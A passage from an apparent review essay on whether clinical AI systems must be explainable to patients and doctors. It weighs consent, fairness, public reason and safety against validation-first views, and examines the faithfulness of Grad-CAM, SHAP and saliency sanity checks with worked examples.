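This reply compares two different things. Trial participants and effect sizes are facts about testing, and a doctor can have the same facts about a black box if somebody has tested it properly. She could tell Mary who was in the test group and how many women with a score like hers went on to develop cancer. An answer to Mary's "why" is still sometimes useful. If the figure depends heavily on a family history that a clerk entered wrongly, for example, Mary can correct the record. When no answer would change what she does, the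 reasons might still reassure her or help her accept the result, but it is hard to see why her consent would be invalid without them.

*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a system that gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of being malignant. The patient asks why, and the radiologist can offer only the score and a heat map. Ankolekar suggests that patients need to know what the system recommends and for which decision, its confidence level and what that means in practice, where it is known to perform badly, and what the alternatives are. A doctor could explain all of this without knowing how the network reached 87%. Gerdes likewise argues in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare* that rigorous validation can do much to support the autonomy of patients and physicians.

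Some ethicists reject even a duty to tell patients that their clinician is using AI. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) warns that hospitals and developers could use disclosure to avoid accountability, claiming that they did their duty by telling the patient about the system, even if it was unsuitable. They could use explanations that patients sign for but do not understand in the same way. This is a good reason not to treat disclosure as a defence when something goes wrong, but a weaker reason for not telling patients, since a hospital can inform them and remain accountable.

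### Fairness and contestation

Clinical AI can work less well for some groups than for others, often because the training data included few people from those groups. The argument from fairness is that people harmed by a biased output should be able to challenge it, which requires knowing what it was based on. With a black box, they can't see this and may not even suspect there is anything to challenge.

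A program that decides how soon patients see a heart specialist might give low priority to a woman from a remote village, partly because her record shows few earlier appointments. In the training data, people with few appointments were mostly healthy, but she has few because the hospital is three hours away. If the hospital's letter listed "few previous appointments" among the reasons, she could object that the number reflects how hard it is for her to get to the hospital more than how healthy her heart is.

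Da Silva considers explanations neither necessary nor sufficient for finding bias, and notes that Obermeyer and colleagues identified bias in 2019 in a system that was not explainable. He also cites evidence that the quality of several common post hoc methods varies between protected groups, so the explanations can themselves be unfair. A more basic difficulty is that bias is a pattern across many patients, while an explanation of one output concerns one patient and may look sensible. For example, a patient's small number of earlier appointments could easily pass for a sign of good health. The hospital would be more likely to find the problem by comparing the program's error rates for rural and urban patients.

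Supporters can reply that the woman cannot tell from error rates whether the program was wrong about her. They are right, but she might be able to contest the decision without a full explanation. Freyer and colleagues describe a proposal by Ploug and Holm, who ask for "contestability" instead of explainability. They want patients to have enough information about the use of data, possible biases, the system's performance and its role in the decision to dispute the result on reasonable grounds. If the woman learned that the program made twice as many errors with rural patients, she could ask a cardiologist to reassess her case. A list of the data held about her would help her find mistakes in her record.

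The fairness argument therefore mostly supports providing information about the whole model and its test results, broken down by group. Reasons for a single output are also useful when the patient knows something about her circumstances that the developers did not consider.

### Public justification

Another argument draws on public reason, an idea in political philosophy associated with John Rawls. It holds that people who exercise political power must justify it with reasons that citizens with different religious and moral views can accept. Da Silva describes how the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure applies this idea to AI. Maclure argues that health is a vital interest, so people have a right to know why an organisation made a decision that affects their health. An organisation that cannot explain its algorithm's decision cannot give them reasons they can examine. Maclure concludes that the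 law should require organisations to show that they can explain and justify such decisions.

Maclure answers the common objection that human thinking is opaque too. Individual reasoning is fallible and often unclear, Maclure agrees, but people make important decisions within institutions. Courts hold hearings and publish judgments, and administrative bodies review decisions. These procedures produce reasons that go beyond one official's private thinking. Maclure thinks a black box has no equivalent, because nobody can translate its inner workings into a justification in ordinary language.

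Da Silva agrees that the focus should be on institutions but reaches the opposite conclusion, that public reason does not support a strong requirement for explainable medical AI. Public reason demands reasons why the use of an AI system is permitted, and existing reviews can produce them. Before a medical tool reaches patients, it may have to go through ethics boards, clinical trials, a review of safety and effectiveness, an assessment of costs and benefits, and professional guidelines. Each step can produce reasons for or against using the tool, and none requires anyone to know how it works inside. If these reviews are too weak, Da Silva argues, governments should improve them for all medical products.

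He defends the use of "at least lower risk" systems, but only if their performance is rigorously tested. He also wants regulators to demand explanations of how developers built their tools, and with co-authors he has called for regular outside audits of systems that keep learning after approval. Post hoc explanations can be part of an audit, but he thinks they should not always decide its outcome. For example, if a tool had performed well on diverse patients for a long time and its SHAP values then suggested that it relied on strange inputs, he would investigate further but leave it on the market.

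A defender of Maclure could answer that approval justifies using a system in general, but not its result in a particular case. If a program puts a woman fortieth on the waiting list for a kidney, its success in trials explains why the hospital uses it, but not why she is fortieth. Da Silva responds that a widely used framework for fair rationing requires public decisions, relevant reasons and a chance to appeal, and that a hospital could meet all three requirements while using a black box.

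The disagreement is then about whether she can make a real appeal without knowing the reasons for her place. She could if a panel reconsidered her case from the beginning, but not if it only checked that the program had run correctly. The defender's point is also stronger for rationing than for diagnosis. A patient and her doctor both want the diagnosis to be right, so evidence of accuracy is directly relevant. People on a waiting list are competing with one another, and even a perfectly accurate prediction does not determine who should come first.

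Da Silva holds that public reason requires reasons based on a system's purpose and testing. Maclure goes further and calls for the reasons behind individual decisions.

### Safety

The simplest argument is about safety. AI systems make some mistakes for bad reasons, and a clinician who can see a bad reason can reject the advice. For example, a program advises against giving a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug and lists recent surgery as the main reason. The doctor knows that the surgeon cancelled the operation, so she corrects the record. Without the explanation, she would have only a low score and might withhold a drug that could prevent lasting disability.

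Freyer and colleagues cite Verdicchio and Perin, who think explanations may help doctors recognise unreliable suggestions and respond to them responsibly. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* adds that opacity may worsen automation bias, because clinicians cannot examine the basis of a recommendation and may overestimate its objectivity.

The explanation has to cover the individual output and be short enough to read at the bedside. It also has to give the reasons that actually produced the output. If it lists "recent surgery" when the model relied on something else, the doctor could check the wrong part of the record.

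Critics also expect explanations to do harm. A plausible reason can make wrong advice more convincing, and some of the papers in Freyer and colleagues' review dismiss post hoc methods as "fool's gold" that gives clinicians a false sense of security. Three of the 17 papers in favour of a requirement accept this criticism and call instead for models that people can read directly.

Researchers can test this argument, unlike the others. They could give two groups of doctors the same patients and the same advice, some of it wrong, and show only one group the reasons for it. If the argument is right, the doctors who see the reasons should overrule more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the correct advice. If they do no better, or follow the wrong advice more often, hospitals cannot defend those explanations as a safety measure. Patients might still have a claim to reasons on grounds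 of consent or fairness.

### What do patients and clinicians say they want?

Patients generally say they want explanations. The largest survey, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), covered 13,806 patients from 74 hospitals in 43 countries. They were broadly positive about AI but preferred explainable systems and wanted physicians to lead the decisions. The survey used a convenience sample, so the results may not represent patients in those countries.

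Professionals in Romania gave similar answers. *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry* (Mihut, Pantea and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 287 people, about half of whom worked in dentistry. The rest were lawyers, forensic physicians, health administrators and patient representatives. Asked how important it was for AI to explain its decisions clearly, 84.3% gave a score of 8 or more out of 10, and 87.8% said they would not trust a recommendation whose reasoning they could not verify. But they rated almost every safeguard highly. For instance, 91.3% wanted developers to test systems on diverse populations before approval. Respondents valued both explanation and testing, but the survey does not show which they would give up if they had to choose.

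People do not always make clear what they mean by an explanation. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025), 31 of 42 participants thought it important for a provider to explain how a decision was made from an AI result. A cardiologist could do that even with a black-box system, by describing how she weighed its result against the patient's other tests. In Norway, Dunker and colleagues surveyed 129 patients and 64 staff. Of the patients, 50% worried that staff would not understand the AI well enough, and 54% worried about who would be responsible for errors, as did 70% of the staff. In written comments, both groups connected trust with documented performance and good training data, as well as with understanding how a system reaches its conclusions. Only 11% of the invited patients took part, and they may have been unusually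 interested in the subject.

People's answers also change when they have to choose between systems. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) compares two earlier studies. In one, dermatology patients chose between systems with different features, and explainability accounted for 26.6% of the weight in their choices, against 20.6% for diagnostic accuracy. About four in ten said they would not rely on a system if neither they nor their clinician could trace its decisions. In the other, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, members of two British citizens' juries had to choose between a more accurate system and a more explainable one. Between 86% and 92% preferred accuracy for health care, though they favoured explainability in areas such as criminal justice.

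Interviews and group discussions show the same disagreement. In *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* (2026), which reports on focus groups in Germany, participants who took a view were split about evenly on whether they minded a black box if it was proven to perform better. Participants wanted developers to disclose the system's accuracy and the types of data behind it. Clinicians in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (2025), a study of software that reads heart tracings, were unsure whether their patients would want explainable AI. One said that explanations made patients more anxious nine times out of ten. The clinicians agreed that patients want accurate systems and a clinician who takes responsibility.

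These wishes do not settle what doctors and hospitals owe patients. Most of the surveys asked about explanations without mentioning any trade-off, so even a rating of 10 out of 10 does not show how many missed cancers a person would accept in exchange for them. People can also want something that does not help them. If the safety experiments showed that a kind of explanation led doctors to make more mistakes, its popularity would not be a good reason to require it.

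Patients' lack of interest also doesn't remove a duty to explain. Surgeons have to tell patients about the side effects of an operation, even though many never ask. Surveys can show which information patients would use in making a decision, which matters to the argument from consent. They also suggest a practical approach to the disagreement in the German focus groups, which is for the doctor to offer whatever explanation she has and let the patient decide how much of it to hear.

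## Is proof that a system works enough?

Many critics of an explainability requirement think doctors should require good evidence that clinical AI works, as they already do for drugs. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View. It holds that a clinician may use a black box's output if the system has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and devices. The opposing Explanation View holds that the clinician also needs an explanation that lets them understand why the system produced that output. Holm assumes the system has been properly tested, so the disagreement is about what else, if anything, the clinician needs.

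### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for putting tests first, in the 2019 paper that the WHO's experts cited. According to Grote's summary in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), London argues that medicine and machine learning both produce powerful tools while knowledge of the underlying causes lags behind.

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. Doctors prescribed it for pain for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. The psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania. Psychiatrists still prescribe it, though researchers are unsure how it steadies mood.

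London also argues that mechanistic theories have misled doctors. From the 1880s, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit, because they believed taking out more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. An American trial that began in 1971 found that women who had less extensive operations lived just as long. In the 1990s, many women with advanced breast cancer had very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, on the theory that more of the drug would kill more of the cancer. Randomised trials reported from 1999 found that these women lived no longer than those on ordinary doses.

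Researchers expected beta-carotene, a substance related to vitamin A, to protect against lung cancer. In January 1996, researchers stopped a trial in about 18,000 smokers, former smokers and asbestos workers early. Those who took beta-carotene with vitamin A had developed 28% more lung cancers than the rest, and 17% more of them had died.

Each time, doctors had a plausible explanation, and only a trial showed that it was wrong. London's conclusion applies to fields where causal knowledge is patchy. A structural engineer can calculate whether an arch will carry a load because engineers know nearly all the relevant causes. Doctors rarely know that much, so London trusts good test results more than a theory of why something should work.

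### What does a less accurate model cost?

If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because people can understand how it works, some patients will have missed diagnoses or unnecessary tests as a result. London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless it benefits patients enough to make up for the harm.

Blackman's review of 34 publications, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), adds a mathematical argument. Let M be the set of all models that could do a task, E the explainable ones among them, and A(m) the accuracy of a model m. Every model in E is also in M, so:

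max A(m) over E ≤ max A(m) over M

A rule that allows only explainable models therefore cannot raise the best achievable accuracy, and may lower it or leave it unchanged. But developers never search through all possible models, and when data are scarce, using a simple form can lead them to a better model than they would otherwise have found. The limit on accuracy is also not an argument against post hoc explanations, which a developer can usually add without changing the model.

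Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend readable systems against London's charge. Clinicians may prefer them to more accurate black boxes, and a system can help patients only if clinicians use it. In an invented example, 100 patients are getting worse and no one has noticed. A black box flags 90 of them, but doctors act on only half of its alerts, so 45 patients get help. A readable model flags 80, and doctors act on three quarters of its alerts, so 60 get help. Researchers would have to measure how doctors respond in practice. London can accept the point, because he wants trials that compare patients' outcomes with and without the system, and those outcomes would reflect the doctors' behaviour as well as the software's accuracy.

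Under London's full standard, developers should name the specific tasks a system is for, test it on several data sets, compare it with usual care in prospective trials, and keep auditing it afterwards. Few systems had gone through anything like this when Babic, Gerke and colleagues made a similar case in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). They reported that most AI devices on the US market had reached it by showing "substantial equivalence" to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. London's argument does not exempt such devices from having to provide explanations, since they lack the evidence that was supposed to make explanations unnecessary. But it implies that a trial would be a better remedy than an explanation such as a heat map.

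### Two kinds of "why"

The comparison with drugs confuses how a treatment works with why a doctor recommends it to a particular patient. A psychiatrist cannot say how lithium works, but she can say why she recommends it to this patient. He has had two episodes of mania, lithium prevented relapses in trials with similar patients, and his kidneys are healthy. If a black box recommended lithium for him, she could not explain the recommendation either, unless she worked out the reasons herself.

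Blackman's review has the same difficulty. It compares black boxes with idiopathic diagnoses, in which the cause of the illness is unknown, and cites an estimate that up to two thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom. It also notes that about half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone. But a doctor who calls an illness idiopathic can usually list the causes she ruled out, and a guideline committee can usually explain its recommendations, even when the evidence is weak.

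The comparison works better when the output is one piece of evidence among several, like a laboratory result. If the psychiatrist had a program that had proved accurate at estimating the risk of relapse, she could use its estimate without knowing how the program reached it and still give her own reasons for choosing lithium. Babic and colleagues point out that many doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe. They rely on the regulator's approval and the scrutiny of other experts, and they could rely on a tested program in the same way.

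### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, draw on the philosophy of computer simulation to reach a similar conclusion. They begin with a problem for post hoc explanations. Suppose program A classifies moles, and program P produces a heat map of what A relied on. A doctor who accepts the heat map needs a reason to believe that P describes A correctly, and P may be just as hard to inspect as A. An interpretable model avoids this problem because a reader can follow its calculation without a second program.

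Their alternative is "computational reliabilism". A person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives correct results most of the time. In their example, a program calculates chemotherapy doses, and staff may believe that today's dose is right because the program is reliable. Four kinds of evidence can show this:

- checks of the program's output against known solutions and experimental data
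- tests of whether the results depend on questionable assumptions in the model
- a record of successes and failures in earlier use
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma also give a formal condition, which amounts to this:

P(next results trustworthy | reliable system) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable system that has been lucky so far)

Grote finds this condition too weak, because a system can meet it by beating a poor one. If the lucky system is right half the time, a system that is right 55% of the time meets the condition, but no oncologist would let it set doses. He also thinks the four kinds of evidence need more detail, including how accurate a medical system has to be. Durán and Jongsma are unclear about transparency, by which they mean insight into the algorithm's workings. They write in their abstract that reliabilism does not require it, but later they call it necessary,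 though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

In their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of these arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear. They began with the gap between justified belief and justified action, arguing that a reliable output does not tell a doctor what to do. A program might correctly report that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill.

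Holm places the gap within evidence-based medicine, which supporters of validation often cite in their favour. Doctors who practise it look for the best evidence, appraise it critically and apply it to their patient. Blackman's review argues that they can do this with a black box by examining how developers built and tested it and whether the training data included people like the patient. Holm objects to relying on validation alone, arguing that evidence-based medicine also includes the patient's values and that doctors should make many decisions together with patients. He accepts that validation may be enough for some decisions, but thinks these shared ones also call for an explanation. Mary's choice between surgery and hormone treatment would be one of them. A program that measures the size of her tumour might not need an explanation, since she and her doctor have little to decide about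 a measurement.

### When an explanation suggests the wrong treatment

London shares the WHO experts' worry that a doctor may mistake a predictive feature for a cause, as with the −5 for antibiotics in the sepsis example. He mentions a model that linked a negative cocaine test to a higher chance of hospital readmission. No doctor would conclude from this that a patient should take cocaine, but other mistakes of this kind are easier to make.

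Babic and colleagues say that post hoc explanations give people "ersatz understanding". They warn that users combine explanations with their existing beliefs to form a misleading story. A doctor who already believes in giving antibiotics early is more likely to take the −5 as support for that belief.

In the best-known example, a 2015 study of pneumonia by Rich Caruana and colleagues, patients with asthma appeared less likely to die than other patients, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had lowered their death rate. Caruana and colleagues preferred a readable model to a more accurate neural network because they could correct the weight the readable model gave to asthma.

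London responds that the low score was correct. Given the care they normally received, patients with asthma were less likely to die. It would be a mistake to use the score for a different purpose, such as deciding who can safely go home. He therefore thinks developers should restrict a system to the decisions they have tested it on.

London is right about the score, but sending low-risk patients home is an obvious use for a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia. A test on old records would not have revealed the danger, because the patients in those records had already received intensive care. A trial in which the score decided who went home could have revealed it, but would have put people with asthma at risk. Looking at what the model had learned was safer and cheaper. This is a good reason for developers to examine a model before a trial, but it does not show that every doctor should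 get a list of features with every score.

Holm offers a more general defence of simplified explanations. The ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and the forces between them but still helps people understand how gases behave. Similarly, a simplified account of a black box might leave out most of the calculation and still be a real explanation. Holm accepts that such accounts would have to meet the standards of validated scientific models. Scientists accept the gas law because it predicts pressures correctly within known limits, and an explanation method would need a comparable record.

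### Do test results carry over to the next hospital?

Grote argues that an AI system's performance can change even between two hospitals in the same city, because they may use different cameras, label their data differently or treat different kinds of patients. The software stays the same, as the compound in a lithium carbonate tablet does, but the data it receives change. Grote cites a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many photographs from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting.

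Updates are another difference. A company can replace a model overnight, and the trial then describes a version that the hospital no longer uses.

These differences weaken the claim that one good trial is enough, but they do not show that explanations would help. A trial run in the hospital would have revealed that the program in Thailand could not grade dark photographs, without anyone needing to understand how it worked. The obvious remedy is external validation, which means testing a system on patients from places or times other than those it was built on, and repeating the tests after changes. London already asks for several data sets and continuing audits.

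Understanding a system does have one advantage over testing it, because it can show where the system will fail before anyone tries it there. Grote describes research on models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many had learned shortcuts, patterns that predict the answer in the training data but have no medical bearing on it, such as text printed on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Anyone who knew that a model relied on printed text could predict that it would perform worse at a hospital that labels its X-rays differently.

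Lithium supports London's argument less well. Psychiatrists do not know how it steadies mood, but they know that the kidneys remove it from the body and that too much is poisonous. They therefore measure its level in the blood and take extra care with patients who have kidney disease. They understood enough about the drug to see this danger without a separate trial for every such patient. If a black box has good test results but doctors do not know where it is likely to fail, they have less to guide them than they do with lithium.

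### One unusual patient

A system's overall accuracy may be a poor guide to its accuracy for a particular patient, even at the hospital that tested it. A hypothetical program might read chest scans correctly for 96% of patients who have not had lung surgery but only 60% of those who have. Among 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have had surgery, it would be right 912 + 30 = 942 times, an overall accuracy of 94%. A doctor whose patient has had lung surgery should use the 60% figure, if anyone has measured it. If that patient has also had tuberculosis and was born with one lung smaller than the other, there may be no comparable group to measure.

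Grote notes that drug trials have the same limitation. They estimate an average effect, and doctors regularly treat people unlike those in the trials. London thinks doctors then rely on mental associations that they may be unable to explain.

McCradden and Stedman (2024), in *Explaining decisions without explainability?*, suggest that doctors should concentrate on the patient instead of the model. In their example, a model predicts that two patients are ready to leave hospital and unlikely to return within 48 hours. One lives in the city, has private insurance and could easily return. The other lives in a rural area, has poor insurance and tends not to seek care when she needs it. If the prediction is wrong, the second patient is in much more danger, so a doctor might reasonably keep her in hospital longer. The doctor can make that decision and record the reasons for it without knowing how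 the model works.

In McCradden and Stedman's second case, a doctor types a patient's symptoms into ChatGPT to look for possible diagnoses. They compare this to using a search engine, and argue that accepting ChatGPT's answer as definite would be as unreasonable as picking a random search result and treating it as the diagnosis. They advise the doctor to ask whether a similar physician without ChatGPT would consider the decision reasonable, what other evidence supports it, and how much harm it could do if it is wrong.

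This advice is sensible when the doctor has other evidence to weigh, but less useful when the program's advantage is that it detects something no doctor can. If the program predicts kidney failure from hundreds of entries in the record of a patient who looks well, a similar physician without the program would probably send her home. A doctor who always did what that physician would do would lose the early warning.

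### When the doctor and the system disagree

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, use examples from breast cancer to separate three situations that look alike to the doctor. In the first, she has copied a patient's earlier treatment incorrectly, and the program has the correct record. In the second, the program misreads an image and reports late-stage cancer in a woman who has no complaints. Finding the error settles the disagreement in both cases. In the third, the doctor sees no cancer, the program reports an early stage, and the evidence fits either conclusion. Because she carries all the responsibility, she may feel that she has to justify her judgement against the program's, even though nobody has to justify the program's output.

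Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, a doctor who disagrees with the program must consult a second physician. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), they expected some doctors to get around this by looking at the program's diagnosis first and fitting their own to it. One solution is a program that responds only after the doctor has entered her diagnosis. Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, object to the idea that a doctor has more to justify only when she and the program disagree. If both miss the same tumour, the rule doesn't require a second physician.

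The other standard answers are to defer to the system or to overrule it. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) tests all three on an invented case. A 75-year-old with kidney disease and a history of gut bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. A well-tested program recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who is stable and afraid of another bleed. Up to 30% of people with an untreated clot in the lung die, but a clot this small may not need treatment, and the guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

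A good test record does not settle this disagreement, because there is no agreed correct answer to score the program against. Its advice could be excellent for preventing new clots and still be poor for a patient for whom bleeding is the greater danger. The doctor needs to know which outcome the program was built to improve and whether it uses the patient's history of bleeding. The developers could tell her both without explaining the individual recommendation.

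She might also want to know how much the history of bleeding affected the recommendation. Babic and colleagues suggest letting users change the inputs to see how the output changes. She could delete the bleed from a copy of the record and run the program again. If the recommendation stays the same, the bleed probably had little influence on it, which gives her a reason to discount the advice. This is only a rough check, because inputs can interact. For example, the bleed might have mattered if the patient's kidneys had been healthy.

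Pozzi and colleagues think the doctor and the program may both be partly right. In this case, a short course of blood thinners might be better than either the full dose or no treatment, and the doctor might not have considered it if the program's recommendation had matched hers.

### Are a colleague's reasons any better?

The reasons people give for their decisions are less reliable than they sound. A radiologist may recognise a tumour at a glance and only then mention its ragged edge, which may not be what made her recognise it. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who reject the assumptions that people can effectively inspect human decisions and that AI should be more transparent than people. If doctors can only explain their decisions afterwards, and may be wrong, it seems unfair to demand more from software.

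In a reply reported by Grote, Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that malfunctions in technical systems come from poor design choices, and that people need to be able to examine the technical details to correct them. Their argument supports giving engineers and auditors access to the system, but it does not show that the doctor using it needs an explanation.

Being able to ask questions may matter more to the doctor. The doctor can ask whether the radiologist would still suspect a tumour if she knew that the patient had had surgery there. The answer may change the diagnosis, even if the radiologist was wrong about what first caught her eye. Most image-reading programs cannot answer such questions. Language models can, but their answers do not necessarily show what produced the original advice.

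Scale is another reason why a stricter standard for software is reasonable, since a program's blind spot can affect patients at every hospital that buys it, not just one radiologist's patients. But scale supports stricter testing more than it supports requiring explanations. Software is also easier to test, because researchers can run a program on 10,000 old scans, more than any radiologist would agree to read for a test.

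### What both camps accept

Supporters and critics of an explainability requirement agree that an explanation cannot replace testing. Grote, who favours models that are interpretable by design, praises London for insisting on evidence about patients' health. Durán and Jongsma, who defend black boxes, accept that insight into an algorithm can add to the evidence that it is reliable.

They also largely agree that a black box should not make important medical decisions by itself. Blackman's review finds the case against such use compelling, but concludes that the arguments so far do not justify requiring explanations from systems that only advise a clinician. It criticizes many supporters of a requirement for writing as if every black box decided alone.

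Babic and colleagues make an exception for rationing. If a hospital used predictions of kidney damage to decide who gets one of its few dialysis machines, they would want an interpretable model from the start, even if it was less accurate.

The remaining dispute is about well-tested systems that advise a doctor who makes the final decision. Blackman's review found no consensus on whether explanations are necessary in such cases, and no movement towards one over the six years its 34 publications cover.

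## Do explanation methods report what the model did, and are readable models a way out?

An explanation can help someone check an AI system only if it matches what the system did. Heat maps and feature attributions come from calculations run alongside the model, so they can be wrong even when the model is right. How much to trust them depends partly on what those calculations measure.

### From a gradient to a heat map

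Many heat maps start from a gradient, which measures how much a model's score changes when one input changes slightly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrate this with a model that has two inputs:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

If w₁ is 3 and w₂ is −1, raising the first input by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3, and raising the second by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1. The gradient is the pair (3, −1). For an X-ray with a million pixels, the software calculates a million such numbers, one for each pixel, and colours each pixel according to the size of its number.

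This simple version can give a number near zero to a pixel that helped raise the score, because a small change to one pixel hardly affects a score that is already close to its maximum. A method called integrated gradients avoids this problem by turning a blank image into the real one in small steps and adding up the gradients along the way.

Grad-CAM, the method in most of the medical tests described below, works on one of the network's later layers instead of on the pixels. That layer holds a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, set out the calculation in two steps. The first gives each feature map Fₖ a weight αₖ, which is the average gradient of the score across the cells of that map.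 The second combines the maps and sets negative values to zero:

heat map = max(0, α₁F₁ + α₂F₂ + …)

Suppose there are two feature maps, with weights of 2 and −1. In a cell where the first map has the value 3 and the second has 1, the weighted sum is 6 − 1 = 5, and the cell lights up. In a cell with the values 0.5 and 4, the sum is 1 − 4 = −3, which the method sets to zero. That cell counted against the diagnosis, but on the finished map it looks the same as a cell that had no influence.

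The software stretches Grad-CAM's grid of cells over the image. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026), a study of mammograms, the cells were about 6 mm across, too coarse to show the shape of a small lesion.

### A Shapley calculation with two inputs

With two inputs, SHAP has only two orders to average over. Take an invented model that predicts sepsis from lactate and blood pressure:

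| What the model has for this patient | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither value | 10% |
| Lactate only | 18% |
| Blood pressure only | 14% |
| Both values | 30% |

Lactate adds 8 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second. Blood pressure adds 4 or 12.

Lactate: ½ × [(18 − 10) + (30 − 14)] = 12

Blood pressure: ½ × [(14 − 10) + (30 − 18)] = 8

The shares add up to exactly 20 points, the difference between 10% and 30%. Separately, the two values add only 8 and 4 points. The other 8 points come from the combination, and SHAP gives half of them to each input, so the shares don't show how much of the increase came from the combination.

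A second model, in which lactate always adds 12 points and blood pressure always adds 8, would get the same attribution. If a nurse discarded the blood pressure reading as faulty, the first model's estimate would fall to 18% and the second's to 22%. A doctor who saw only the attribution could not tell which model she was using.

Most models cannot run on "lactate only", because they need a value in every field. The software usually fills the empty fields with values from other patients and averages the predictions. Some of the resulting combinations of values would be very rare in a real patient, yet the model's response to them affects the shares. With 22 inputs, there are also more than four million subsets of inputs to test, so the software often has to estimate the shares from a sample or exploit the structure of the model.

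### Scrambling the model

The best-known test of faithfulness checks whether an explanation depends on the model at all. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its heat map should look very different from the original.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM, because their maps did not change however much of the network the researchers randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, but the positive and negative values no longer matched the originals. Some maps also looked very much like the output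 of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a model.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the wrong answers. Guided backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the image. The researchers compare the shuffling to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If an explanation stayed the same after that, it could not have depended on the link between scan and diagnosis.

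*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of these checks depend on the task. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the answer, guided backpropagation passed too. Failing on one set of images is therefore not enough to reject a method for every task. A pass doesn't prove much either, because a map can change with the model's weights and still highlight the wrong part of the image.

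### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heat map methods with radiologists on ten chest X-ray findings. Two radiologists drew reference outlines, and a separate group marked the same images, which showed how much experts differ. A map counted as a hit if its hottest point fell inside the reference outline.

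Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists'. It did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. The network detected support devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the finding above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5.)

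A miss like this can occur because the map is wrong about what the network used, or because the network used something other than the device and the map shows this correctly. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know which.

Jaheen's mammography study helps to distinguish maps that misrepresent a network from networks that rely on the wrong tissue. Across 1,345 views with cancer, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the lesion or within 5 mm of it in 58% of views of less dense breasts, but only 44% of views of dense ones. About half of that difference arose because the two groups had different kinds of cancer and image, mainly because dense breasts more often had calcifications, which were harder to locate. Jaheen then removed pixels from the images. In 94% to 99% of views, removing the pixels that the map ranked highest lowered the network's score more than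 removing those it ranked lowest. So the maps contained information about the networks, and the networks relied less on the cancer in dense breasts. If a network relies on the wrong tissue, a map that highlights the tumour is less faithful than one that highlights that tissue.

Akter and colleagues found that training a network to produce better-placed maps did not reliably make the maps more faithful. On MRI scans of brain tumours, their training method raised the share of maps with the hottest point inside the tumour from 27% to 36%. Faithfulness improved on one test, worsened on another and stayed the same on a third. Earlier researchers had shown that a program could predict the tumour type in these scans from information outside the tumour. This may be why the original network classified about 95% of the pituitary tumours correctly, although the hottest point fell inside the tumour in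 only 7% of them.

### Hiding what the map marks

A more direct test is to cover the parts of an image that a map ranks as important and see whether the model's confidence falls. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) removed patches from breast MRI scans in order of importance and measured the area under the confidence curve. A smaller area means that confidence fell faster and the map is more faithful.

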